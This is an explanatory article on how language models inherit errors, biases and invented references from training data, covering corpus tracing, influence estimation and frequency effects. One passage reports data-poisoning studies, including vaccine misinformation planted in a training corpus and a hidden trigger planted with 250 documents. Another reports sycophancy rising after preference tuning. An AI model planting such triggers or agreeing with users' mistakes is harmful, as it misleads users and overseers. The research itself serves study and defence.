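# Training-data artifacts in language models: inherited errors, biases and fabricated references

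## How a language model learns from text

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, gets most of its information about the world from a training corpus, a body of text that runs to trillions of words, many of them from web pages. The corpus covers some subjects in depth and others hardly at all, and it contains false statements and prejudices. Models reproduce much of this. Where the corpus lacks a fact, a model often invents something plausible, such as a reference to a paper that nobody wrote. Such patterns are called training-data artifacts. They are hard to spot because the false sentences read as smoothly as the true ones. Explaining them requires some knowledge of the training procedure, whose first and most expensive stage never checks whether a statement is true.

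### Tokens, predictions and the loss

In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model as a system that takes some text, called the context, and assigns a probability to each possible next word. In practice, models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before training, an algorithm builds the list of tokens and gives any sequence of letters that appears often enough its own token. Because English dominates most corpora, common English words tend to be single tokens, while the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy is split into 27.

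The textbook's running example is the context "So long and thanks for". The model computes a score for every token on its list, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Here are the numbers with the list cut down to four words:

| Possible next word | Score | Probability | Loss if this word comes next |
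|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | .44 | 0.8 |
| the | 0.9 | .33 | 1.1 |
| your | 0.1 | .15 | 1.9 |
| that | −0.5 | .08 | 2.5 |

The last column is the cross-entropy loss. For a single token it is

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next).

The loss is near zero when the model confidently predicts the correct token and large when it confidently predicts a wrong one. The training program averages the loss over many tokens, then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, slightly to lower the average. It repeats this across the whole corpus.

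The training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus. Suppose the same context occurs ten times, eight times before "all" and twice before "the". A model that gives the two words probabilities of .8 and .2 has an average loss of 0.50. An even split has a loss of 0.69, and near-certainty (.99 for "all", .01 for "the") has 0.93, because the loss is very large in the two cases where "the" follows. The same applies to right and wrong answers to a factual question. If eight documents in ten give the wrong answer, the loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of .8, because the loss depends on how often each answer appears, not on whether it is true.

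A real model cannot keep a separate tally for every context. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from over 15 trillion tokens, so it has to rely largely on regularities that hold across many texts. Some of these are useful knowledge and some are not, but the model learns both through the same arithmetic. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model can learn from one sentence that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own*, and can learn to expect "he" from many sentences that begin "The professor said that".

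### From probabilities to text

To generate text, a program picks one token from the distribution, adds it to the context and runs the model again. After "all" is added to the example, "the" becomes the most likely next word, with a probability of .77. Always picking the most likely token produces repetitive prose, so most systems sample, drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. They usually adjust the probabilities first by dividing the scores by a number called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from .44 to .59, and at 0.1 it rises to .95. At 10, the four words are almost equally likely.

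Each answer is one draw from the model's possible answers, so an auditor learns little by asking a question once. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in autumn. The variation suggests that the model had not picked up one particular wrong date from its corpus, since it would probably have repeated that date.

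### From base model to assistant

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the text of the corpus. Most companies keep the details private, but *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on six fully open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives current figures. The largest model has 375 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, and was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and material in many languages. Four smaller models were pretrained on 22 trillion. About 10 trillion tokens of the pretraining data were synthetic, so a model can pick up a false statement from another model's output as well as from a human author.

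Developers also shape the corpus by filtering it. They favour text that resembles Wikipedia or books and remove offensive material, but Jurafsky and Martin note that toxicity filters wrongly flag harmless text by speakers of minority dialects such as African American English. Collection stops at a date called the knowledge cutoff. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a cutoff of 30 September 2024 (Barolo, *From Tokens To Agents*, 2026).

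Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, so an instruction may get a reply or more text of the same sort. The term "base model" has become less precise. After pretraining, the K2-Horizon team continued with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion more carefully chosen tokens, a step known as mid-training, and included instruction-following examples and records of agents at work in a chat format. Anyone who compares a "base" model with its finished version should first find out whether the name refers to the checkpoint before or after mid-training.

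Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark paper built on a widely used open recipe, describes three phases. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, using the same next-token loss as before. Preference tuning then makes the model more likely to give answers that people or other models have rated as better. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model to predict which of two answers a person would choose, then adjusts the language model to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. The last phase, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, scores answers with a fixed rule instead of a learned reward model, for example by checking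 whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

All three phases adjust the probabilities learned in pretraining. Only experiments can determine whether they remove a fault or merely suppress it.

### Hallucination, calibration, abstention, retrieval and probes

Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define hallucination as fluent content that is factually inaccurate or that external evidence does not support. In ordinary use, the word covers any plausible false statement from a model, whatever its cause. Some writers use it only for statements with no basis in the training data or the prompt, which excludes mistakes the model copied faithfully from either. The broader and narrower definitions give different counts for the same answers, so a reported hallucination rate means little without its definition. The broader definition suits users better because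 they cannot see the training data.

A model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives its answers match how often those answers are right. Kalai and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70 per cent of the days with a 70 per cent forecast of rain. A calibrated model can still be inaccurate. For example, a model that gave 365 dates equal probability for every stranger's birthday would be perfectly calibrated but nearly always wrong. The eight-in-ten example shows why the cross-entropy loss pushes base models towards calibration, but later training may make them less calibrated.

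Abstention means declining to answer or saying "I don't know". *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) treats three reasons for abstaining separately: ambiguous questions, limits of knowledge and safety. For limits of knowledge, the researchers used questions about fictional entities, whose answers no model can know. A model could abstain from such questions instead of inventing an answer, and some developers now train for this directly. The *K2-Horizon* team, for example, included abstention in one of the five specialised reinforcement-learning runs for its largest model.

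Retrieval means fetching documents and adding them to the model's context, so its answer no longer depends on its parameters alone. Several studies have found fewer hallucinations with retrieval, though Kalai and colleagues observe that it may not help with miscalculations and that a model can still guess when the search finds nothing useful.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to test what information it contains. They might run a thousand true and a thousand false statements through a model, record the activity at one layer, train the classifier on half the records and test it on the rest. Success shows that the activity differs between true and false statements, but not that the model uses this difference when it writes.

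### What counts as a training-data artifact

A training-data artifact is a pattern in a model's output that comes from what the training corpus contains, repeats or lacks, rather than from the facts or the user's request. In principle, researchers could test for one by changing the corpus and holding everything else fixed. If the pattern is an artifact, it should change too.

A frequency effect is a change in a model's accuracy or choice of answer caused by how often something appears in the corpus. Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, since many documents give it. They are more likely to get the birthday wrong for someone who appears only once, in an obituary. A gap is the extreme case, where the corpus has nothing on the subject. GPT-5's corpus has no text about an election in the spring of 2025, so without web search, its best response to a question about the result is to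 abstain.

An inherited error is a false statement that a model repeats because its corpus contains it. Many web pages contain the false claim that people use only a tenth of their brains, and a base model may well repeat it. Kalai and colleagues describe such cases as "garbage in, garbage out" and note that post-training reduces some of them, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Models also pick up social bias from the corpus. Predicting "he" after "the professor said that" may reflect the corpus accurately, but it is a poor basis for a sentence about a particular professor.

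Most fabricated references arise when a model completes a pattern it has learned well with details it has not learned, rather than when it repeats an error from its training data. The same paper reports the answers three systems gave when asked for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. GPT-4o gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", from Carnegie Mellon in 2002. DeepSeek's model gave a dissertation on algebraic methods from Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama gave one on learning and playing games from MIT in 2007. None had the right title or year. If the models had copied a mistake from the web, their answers would probably have agreed at least in part. They shared only a form, which consisted of a title typical of the field, a well-known university and a credible year. Models can learn this form from every bibliography in the corpus, whereas the true title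 may occur only a handful of times. They would therefore fabricate references even if every reference in the corpus were correct.

This explanation is usually, but not always, right. Once somebody publishes an invented reference, later corpora can include it, and a model trained on them can copy it like any other error.

Corrupted references and misattributed claims are related faults, but they have separate names because a checker finds them in different ways. A corrupted reference cites a real work with wrong details, such as the authors or the year, and a search for the title will normally reveal the error. A misattributed claim credits a real source with something it does not support. The citation itself may be correct, so the checker has to read the source to find the error.

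### Faults that come from elsewhere

Many wrong answers have little to do with what is in the training text. The survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) groups causes by stage into data, training and inference (when the model answers), and notes that they overlap.

Letter counting is the best-known case. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, with no separate letters to count. This makes counting harder but not impossible. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proves that the count for a word is the sum of the counts for its tokens, so a table with one entry per token would be enough. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, spells the word letter by letter and gets 1.

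Tokenisation does not explain every counting error. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), models counted lists of random strings more accurately than the comparison lists, although each string took about four times as many tokens as a comparison item. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that small open models scored near the 33 per cent expected from random guessing when counting letters, and that the Gemma and Qwen models answered "1" almost regardless of the word.

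*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that by November 2025 leading models correctly counted the Rs in "strawberry" but still made mistakes on misspelled variants. The paper offers evidence that developers had trained recent models on that question. If so, the correct answer too is an effect of how often the question appeared in the training data.

A model may also make reasoning errors, such as producing two correct birth years and subtracting them wrongly. More training text about the two people would not help, but having the model write out the intermediate steps often does. According to Barolo, early models failed at multi-step problems partly because they went straight to an answer one or two tokens long.

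Sycophancy, or agreement with a mistaken user, can come from tuning. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked the open model OLMo 3 7B through post-training and found that its rate of sycophancy more than doubled after direct preference optimisation. A model that endorses a user's false date may give the correct one when the user doesn't suggest a date, so auditors should ask the question neutrally before blaming the corpus.

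### The order of work

Someone with a suspicious answer can first trace it by searching the corpus for the statement or its possible source. Tracing deals with one error at a time. Researchers can also predict which facts a model is likely to get wrong and how low its error rate could possibly be. They can then measure errors in references and social bias in the model's actual output, and test how preference tuning affected the faults left by pretraining. Those results guide the choice of remedy, whether in the data, the rewards or the use of retrieval. Some errors will survive any remedy, so the final step is checking the model's output before anyone relies on it.

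## Tracing a false statement to the training corpus

Suppose a model states that people use only a tenth of their brains. To call this an inherited error, an investigator has to show that the claim was in the text the model learned from, and that the model would not have made it otherwise. Searching the corpus can settle the first point, but the second requires changing the corpus and retraining the model, which is so expensive that researchers usually estimate the result instead.

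### Searching the corpus

Reading through trillions of tokens for every query would take far too long. *Infini-gram* (2024) introduced a search engine that avoids this with a suffix array, a kind of alphabetical index that lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that follows it. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other in the list. The search engine finds them in a few dozen steps and counts them from the length of that stretch of the list.

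The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes the training data of its OLMo models, built a tracing tool on this engine. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool compares a whole answer with 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, from every stage of training. From each position in the answer, the tool finds the longest run of tokens that occurs word for word in the training data, then discards runs that lie inside longer ones. It scores each remaining run by multiplying the corpus frequencies of its tokens, so long runs and runs of rare words get the lowest scores. It keeps the lowest-scoring runs, about one for every twenty tokens of the answer. It then fetches up to ten documents for each run and ranks them with BM25, a standard search formula that scores documents by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight. Tracing an average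 answer takes about four and a half seconds.

The method works well when a model has copied a specific phrase. Liu et al. (2025) report in *Going beyond open data* that the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2023, although its pretraining data ended in December 2022. OLMoTrace found the false date in post-training examples, so a search of the pretraining corpus alone would have missed the likely source. Ai2 removed text containing cutoff dates from the post-training data of the 32-billion-parameter model.

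Other errors can't be traced this way. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes asking Olmo 3 32B Think for a conference biography of himself. The model wrongly said that he had co-founded the company co:here and that he now worked at Anthropic. OLMoTrace matched the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" to a document about a man called Matt Hall, and none of the documents it highlighted had anything to do with Willison. The model had probably learned what a biography looks like and made up the details, much as other models made up the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation.

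Even a relevant match does not establish cause. The model may have learned the claim from hundreds of pages that word it differently, in which case deleting the matching page would change nothing. The matching page may also be correcting the claim, since a page that debunks the ten-per-cent myth usually has to state it first. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the answer or as evidence that it is true. Hanna Hajishirzi, who directs language research at Ai2, told GeekWire, "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause".

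A failed search is weak evidence that a statement is absent from the training corpus, because exact matching misses paraphrases. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code after renaming the variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored between 29.7 and 45.3 percentage points below a rival method on a measure of how highly each ranked the true source. Every changed name broke the match, leaving short fragments that also appeared in many unrelated documents.

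### Estimating a document's influence

Influence estimates do not depend on matching words. During training, each document shifts the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on that document. If the same shift also lowers the loss on a false answer, the document pushed the model towards that answer. The usual formula for the influence of a document *d* on an answer *q* is

influence ≈ ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d).

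Here L is the loss, and the gradient ∇L gives how the loss changes with each parameter. The Hessian H is a matrix describing how the gradient changes as the parameters move. For a model with billions of parameters, the Hessian is far too large to compute, so every practical method approximates it. The calculation also requires the model's parameters and training documents, which rules out most commercial systems.

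In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to an entire pretraining corpus. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages, and used a method called TrackStar to score every passage against about 5,400 factual questions. The compressed gradients alone took up 87 terabytes. For comparison, they also ranked the passages with BM25, which matches only words. They checked whether the top ten passages supported the correct answer, and how much training the finished model for one more step on such a passage changed the probability it gave that answer.

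| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but worse at finding passages that influence the model's answer. These are often different passages. For instance, the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but TrackStar's top passage was about another Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may simply have associated the name with Ethiopia. TrackStar's top passages stated the fact more often for larger models and those trained for longer.

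The team also traced 1,592 wrong answers. For 28.5 per cent of them, TrackStar found a passage that supported the model's answer, but many of those answers were actually correct. For example, the answer key listed Ricky Gervais as a comedian, and the model answered "actor". Far more of the retrieved passages shared only part of a name with the question or answer, which suggests that the model was guessing. Inherited errors therefore seem to account for a minority of this model's mistakes. The proportion could be higher for popular myths, since these questions were about facts such as birthplaces and occupations. A current model has learned many more facts, so it would also guess less often.

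No one knows the true source of most facts in a web corpus, so the accuracy of influence scores is hard to check. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, avoided this problem by fine-tuning the small model Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as the value that a made-up function always returns. When one document taught each fact, the influence method TRAK recovered about 90 per cent of the correct documents. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it recovered less than 10 per cent. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70 to 45 per cent. Adding documents that copied the wording of the question but described an irrelevant function reduced TRAK's score almost to zero. The keyword-search method BM25 did well throughout, helped by the functions' unique names. These results matter for inherited errors because a popular misconception appears on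 many pages, and many other pages resemble them.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to two features of the calculation. Standard methods average over a whole document, though only a few of its tokens state the fact. The cross-entropy loss, −ln(p), also has a gradient that shrinks in proportion to 1 − p as the model becomes more confident, so a crucial token with a probability of .99 contributes only a hundredth of its full amount. Using −ln(p/(1 − p)) instead removes the shrinkage. In one test with 50 documents per fact and misleading look-alikes, combining this loss with counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised a simple method's recovery rate from 1 to 100 per cent. On an existing benchmark that checks influence scores by retraining, the new loss improved results by up to 4.9 times.

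### Changing the corpus and retraining

The direct test is to retrain the model without the suspect passages and see whether the false statement disappears. The investigator has to remove paraphrases as well as exact copies, and should repeat each run, because two models trained on identical text can still differ. Chang and colleagues consider such experiments impractical for full-scale pretraining, where even a single run is expensive.

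Adding false text is easier than finding and removing all of it. Alber and colleagues added medical misinformation to the Pile, a widely used training dataset, according to PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government summary of their *Nature Medicine* paper. In a passage quoted by Futurism, the researchers report that harmful content increased by 4.8 per cent after they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 per cent, with vaccine misinformation. The 2,000 false articles cost five US dollars to generate.

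NYU Langone, where the team works, reports that the most popular open-source benchmarks for medical models failed to detect the poisoned ones. A broad exam probably contains too few questions on any one subject for a narrow fault to affect the total score. A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that the corpus was accurate on a particular topic. Checking the models' output against a database of biomedical relationships caught 91.9 per cent of malicious content in a simulation.

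The figure of 0.001 per cent is a share of the whole corpus. The false articles all concerned vaccines, so they made up a much larger share of the text on that subject. In some attacks, the absolute number of documents may matter more than the share. Willison cites research by Anthropic in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a large model. Both experiments show what planted text can do, but they do not measure how many of the errors in existing models came from false text that was already online.

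### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

Most investigators have to piece together weaker evidence, as in the case of "vegetative electron microscopy", a phrase that describes no real laboratory technique. According to Retraction Watch (2025), a Russian chemist noticed it in 2022 in a paper on wastewater, which Springer Nature retracted two years later. By early 2025 the phrase appeared in nearly two dozen articles on Google Scholar, most with authors from Iran.

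Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates scientific fraud, suggested that the phrase came from a bad scan. A two-column article from 1959 had "vegetative" in the left column, directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. Software that read straight across both columns would have joined them. Readers of Retraction Watch proposed a different origin. The Persian words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot, so a slip could turn scanning electron microscopy, a real and common technique, into the nonsense phrase.

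In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) concluded that both errors occurred. They traced the scanning error to two 1950s papers in *Bacteriological Reviews*, and found the phrase in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, so it cannot be the source of the phrase in the Iranian papers.

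The researchers then had several models continue snippets of the original papers. GPT-3 consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", but the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. In one test of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely completions were all versions of the phrase. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers compared what they knew about the models' training data and identified Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, as the most likely source.

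The completions are good evidence that GPT-3 was trained on text containing the phrase, since a model is unlikely to prefer such an odd term by chance. The evidence that the phrase came from Common Crawl is weaker. GPT-3 is over a hundred times larger than GPT-2, so it could have memorised a rare phrase that GPT-2 would have missed even in the same corpus. The test also cannot separate the bad scans from the Iranian papers, as GPT-3 may have learned from both. Nor does it show how the phrase got into papers from the 2020s, whose authors could have used a language model, made the same translation error or copied earlier work. Retraining GPT-3 without each suspected source in turn would show what that source contributed, but only OpenAI could do that.

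The evidence has since become harder to interpret, because a search of a recent corpus will turn up news reports explaining the phrase as well as repetitions of the mistake. Models may have written some of those repetitions. Snoswell and colleagues point out that deleting every page with the phrase would also delete their own article.

### Misconceptions and model size

A widespread misconception, unlike an odd phrase, has no distinctive wording to search for. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested for inherited misconceptions using only models' answers to 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief. The best model, a version of GPT-3, answered 58 per cent of them truthfully, compared with 94 per cent for a human participant.

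Larger models generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model generated a description of a mirror as a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest generated a prediction of seven years of bad luck. This would be expected if the errors were inherited, because a larger model reproduces the patterns in its corpus more closely, including the false ones.

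The researchers tested whether the questions were simply confusing, a particular concern because they had used GPT-3 to select many of them. They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia of the same form. Larger models did better on these controls, so the form was not the problem. Rewording the original questions made little difference to the scores, which suggests that particular phrasings did not cause the models' errors.

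The relationship between model size and TruthfulQA scores has since reversed. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reports that the most capable models now often score highest, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably performs close to human level. Even base models now seem to improve with size, but they still score well below post-trained models of similar general ability, so post-training accounts for part of the gain. The old result is still useful as evidence of how pretraining can teach falsehoods.

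High scores on the benchmark can also be misleading. The original multiple-choice version paired one correct answer with four or five wrong ones, some of which paraphrased each other, so a model could do better than chance by picking the odd one out. The authors now recommend a version with one correct and one incorrect answer. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) addresses another source of inflated scores, clues in the surface wording of the answers. True answers about myths are often denials, so the researchers wanted false answers that contained negations too. These are hard to write because denying a myth produces a true statement, such as "No, the Great Wall is not visible from the Moon."

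Models may also do well on famous myths and badly on specialised ones. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) compared people with GPT-4, Claude and Gemini on 28 items about autism. On average, the models answered wrongly 44.8 per cent of the time and the people 36.2 per cent. About a fifth of the people had a close relationship with someone with autism, which may have helped them, and GPT-4 is now an old model. The scores show that the models endorsed common myths, but not which training documents, if any, they learned those myths from.

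### When the corpus is secret

Outsiders cannot search the training data of most commercial models, but they can still test a suspected inherited error. They can repeat the question to see whether the false answer varies, as it did for Adam Kalai's birthday, and try rewordings and matched controls. If they suspect a particular document, they can give the model its opening and see whether the model supplies the rest. They can also check the dates, since a page published after a model's training ended cannot have caused the error.

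Many investigators search a substitute for the training corpus, such as an open corpus or the live web. Liu and colleagues note that Google Search, which Gemini uses to double-check its answers, is updated in real time and does not match Gemini's training data. A page found today may have been published after the model was trained, and a page the model learned from may no longer be online. An open corpus also lacks any private, licensed or synthetic text that a company used, so failing to find a statement there is only weak evidence that it was absent from the company's training data.

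Finding the claim in a substitute corpus is not conclusive either, because developers discard much of what they collect. Ai2 gathered about 9.3 trillion tokens for Olmo 3 but drew a pretraining mix of 5.9 trillion from them. Even with a fully open model, an investigator who searches the larger collection may find a passage that the model was never trained on.

Researchers can also use an open model as a proxy for a closed one. If the open model makes the same false statement, but stops making it when retrained without the suspect text, then that text can cause the error. The closed model may still have learned the error from other text.

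## Predicting which facts a model will get wrong

Frequency effects make it possible to predict errors before anyone notices them. A model is more likely to get a question wrong when fewer documents in its training corpus connect the question with its answer.

### Counting the relevant documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, tested this on open models with public training data. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", for example, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They used an entity linker, software that matches names to database entries, to count different names for the same person or place together. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a 128-core machine.

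A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. The researchers read one document for each of 300 trivia questions and found that 33 per cent contained the answer and another 27 per cent had some relevant information. Even so, counting documents that mention both names predicted accuracy better than counting those that mention one, since a famous person can have an obscure birthplace. When fewer than five documents mentioned both, the count for either name alone no longer correlated with accuracy.

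BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 per cent of trivia questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents in its training data, and over 55 per cent when there were 10,000. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, it was also over four times as accurate as its 560-million-parameter version.

Questions about rare facts might simply be harder, so the team ran the retraining test. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4 and grouped questions into tenfold bands by number of relevant documents. They then picked 100 questions from each band, deleted every document relevant to them and trained a second model on what was left. Accuracy hardly changed on the rare facts, which the first model had mostly got wrong, but it dropped sharply on the common ones. The deletions removed about 30 per cent of C4, which made the second model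 slightly worse overall. That small loss is unlikely to explain such a large drop on common facts, so losing the relevant documents was probably the main cause.

The paper is also known for estimating how large a model would have to be to match human accuracy on questions about rare facts. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of its parameter count (R² = 0.98). Extending the line to human accuracy gave an estimate of more than 10¹⁸ parameters, about 2.7 million times as many as the largest K2-Horizon model has. This estimate is now of historical interest, because the line described one family of models trained on one corpus, and later models have improved through better data and training as well as size. The link between size and knowledge of rare facts is still useful. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026)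 uses it to estimate closed models' parameter counts from their factual knowledge.

### Learning at each exposure, forgetting in between

*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024, a different team from the one behind TrackStar) investigates why a model needs to see a fact so often. The researchers continued pretraining partly trained OLMo models with some invented passages mixed into the data. One described a government of Mars led by a prime minister called Zorgon. Some passages appeared once and others ten times, 100 training steps apart, either word for word or paraphrased. At each step, the researchers measured the log probability of the correct ending to sentences about the passage. This is the cross-entropy loss with the sign reversed, so higher is better.

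The log probability jumped after each exposure, then sank as the model trained on other text. Repeated exposures added up. After the last one, the model lost the accumulated gain at a steady rate on a logarithmic scale:

share of the gain lost between steps t₁ and t₂ ≈ a × log₁₀(t₂/t₁)

For paraphrased passages and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, *a* was 0.21. The model therefore lost about a fifth of the gain between steps 10 and 100, and another fifth between steps 100 and 1,000. Extending the line to zero suggests that nothing would remain after about 230 billion tokens. If a fact's appearances are further apart than that, the model forgets each one before the next, however long training lasts. The paper calls this interval the learnability threshold. On this estimate, a fact spread evenly through 15 trillion tokens would have to appear about 65 times for the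 model to retain it.

The threshold is a hypothesis, and the number is very rough. The researchers tracked forgetting for only about 1,500 steps, or six billion tokens, and extrapolated far beyond that. Other conditions gave estimates from about 70 billion to over a trillion tokens for the same model size. Training with a sixteenth as much text per step lowered the estimates to between two and nine billion. Thresholds were longer for the 7-billion-parameter model than for the 1-billion-parameter one at comparable stages, so a much larger model might retain rarer facts. The researchers also measured probabilities, not whether the model would give the right answer.

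The experiment helps explain why larger corpora improve recall. Models gained no more from each exposure to a fact late in training than they did earlier, so a larger, more varied corpus probably helps by repeating more facts often enough for the gains to build up. The share of facts that appear only once sets a lower limit on a base model's error rate.

### The same facts in twelve languages

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested successive checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. They also counted the training documents that contained each fact's subject and object in the relevant language. After 1.7 trillion tokens of training, the correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability of a correct answer was 0.93. The correlation was already strong after about 125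 billion tokens.

Such a high correlation does not mean that the count settles whether the model will get a particular fact right. For each language, the researchers found the count that best separated right answers from wrong ones, and checked how many facts it classified correctly. These are some of the results:

| Language | Best dividing count | Facts classified correctly | Correct answers below the count |
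|---|---|---|---|
| English | 108 | 82% | 7 |
| Russian | 370 | 72% | 330 |
| Chinese | 502 | 75% | 296 |
| Arabic | 3,485 | 83% | 209 |
| Catalan | 2,506 | 63% | 384 |
| Spanish | 12 | 60% | 169 |

The Arabic result looks better than it is, because a rule that nearly always predicts failure will score well when a model gets most questions in a language wrong. Almost all the Arabic facts that the rule misclassified were ones the model got right despite a low count.

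The researchers attribute these exceptions mainly to transfer from English. A model trained on many English sentences saying that Paris is the capital of France can use the same names in French, and the Catalan "Bulgària" is close to the English "Bulgaria". Some exceptions were probably lucky guesses, since many involved relations with few possible answers, such as continents and religions. But guessing is unlikely to explain all of them, because the model's internal representations of these questions were more similar to their English versions than was the case for questions about rare facts it got wrong.

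Shared spellings also distort the counts. A search for "France" and "Paris" finds English documents as well as French ones, so the dividing counts for languages in the Latin alphabet are not directly comparable with those for languages in other scripts.

### When a common answer displaces the right one

A model can also get a well-covered fact wrong if a similar question has a much more common answer. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) showed the general tendency to favour common outputs in *Embers of Autoregression*, using tasks with one correct output, where frequency should not matter. GPT-4 reversed lists of words correctly 97 per cent of the time when the result was a likely sentence, but only 53 per cent when it was an unlikely one. It answered 30 when asked to count 29 letters, and 30 is a much more common number in text.

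The researchers also gave GPT-4 a sentence in a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, and it decoded the sentence perfectly. With a shift of 12, which is over 100 times rarer online, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong answer is fluent, so a reader could not spot the error without decoding the message.

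Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, studied the same problem with facts. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, it named Kaplan, who wrote a better-known paper on scaling laws, instead of Yi Tay. The familiar part of the title had apparently outweighed the rest, an effect they call overshadowing.

To rule out false training text as the cause, the team trained models from scratch on artificial statements with a controlled frequency. The statements came in pairs with most of their wording in common but different endings, like "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day". A model that completes "Happy Groundhog" with "Year" has made an overshadowing error. The measure was

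R = P(common answer, given the rare prompt) ÷ P(common answer, given the common prompt).

R rose linearly with the logarithm of the frequency ratio between the two statements, which ranged from 2:1 to 100:1. It also rose when the statements shared more of their wording. Lines fitted to these models' results predicted the error rates of other models, fine-tuned on invented facts, with an average relative error of 8 per cent. Counting only the documents that give the right answer would miss some errors, because the frequency of the rival answer also matters.

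Larger models had higher values of R. This is compatible with the finding that they get more rare facts right, because a larger model can learn more facts overall and still give the common answer when two questions are nearly identical. The models in this experiment had at most 13 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the largest current models.

In the paper's diagnostic, an auditor deletes the words that distinguish a question from a more common one and compares the model's probabilities for each answer before and after the deletion. If they barely change, those words had little influence and the answer is suspect. An auditor who can't see the probabilities can ask both versions repeatedly and compare how often each answer comes up.

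### Facts after the cutoff and facts in reverse

The corpus contains no relevant documents for events after the knowledge cutoff. Facts from the last few months before the cutoff are also at risk, because people keep writing about an event for years and the corpus lacks those later documents. The risk is greatest for a fact that changed shortly before the cutoff. If a country got a new prime minister a month earlier, the corpus will contain years of pages naming the predecessor and only a few weeks of pages naming the successor, so the outdated answer may overshadow the new one. An auditor should take the cutoff from the developer's documentation, since a model can misstate its own, as OLMo 2 did.

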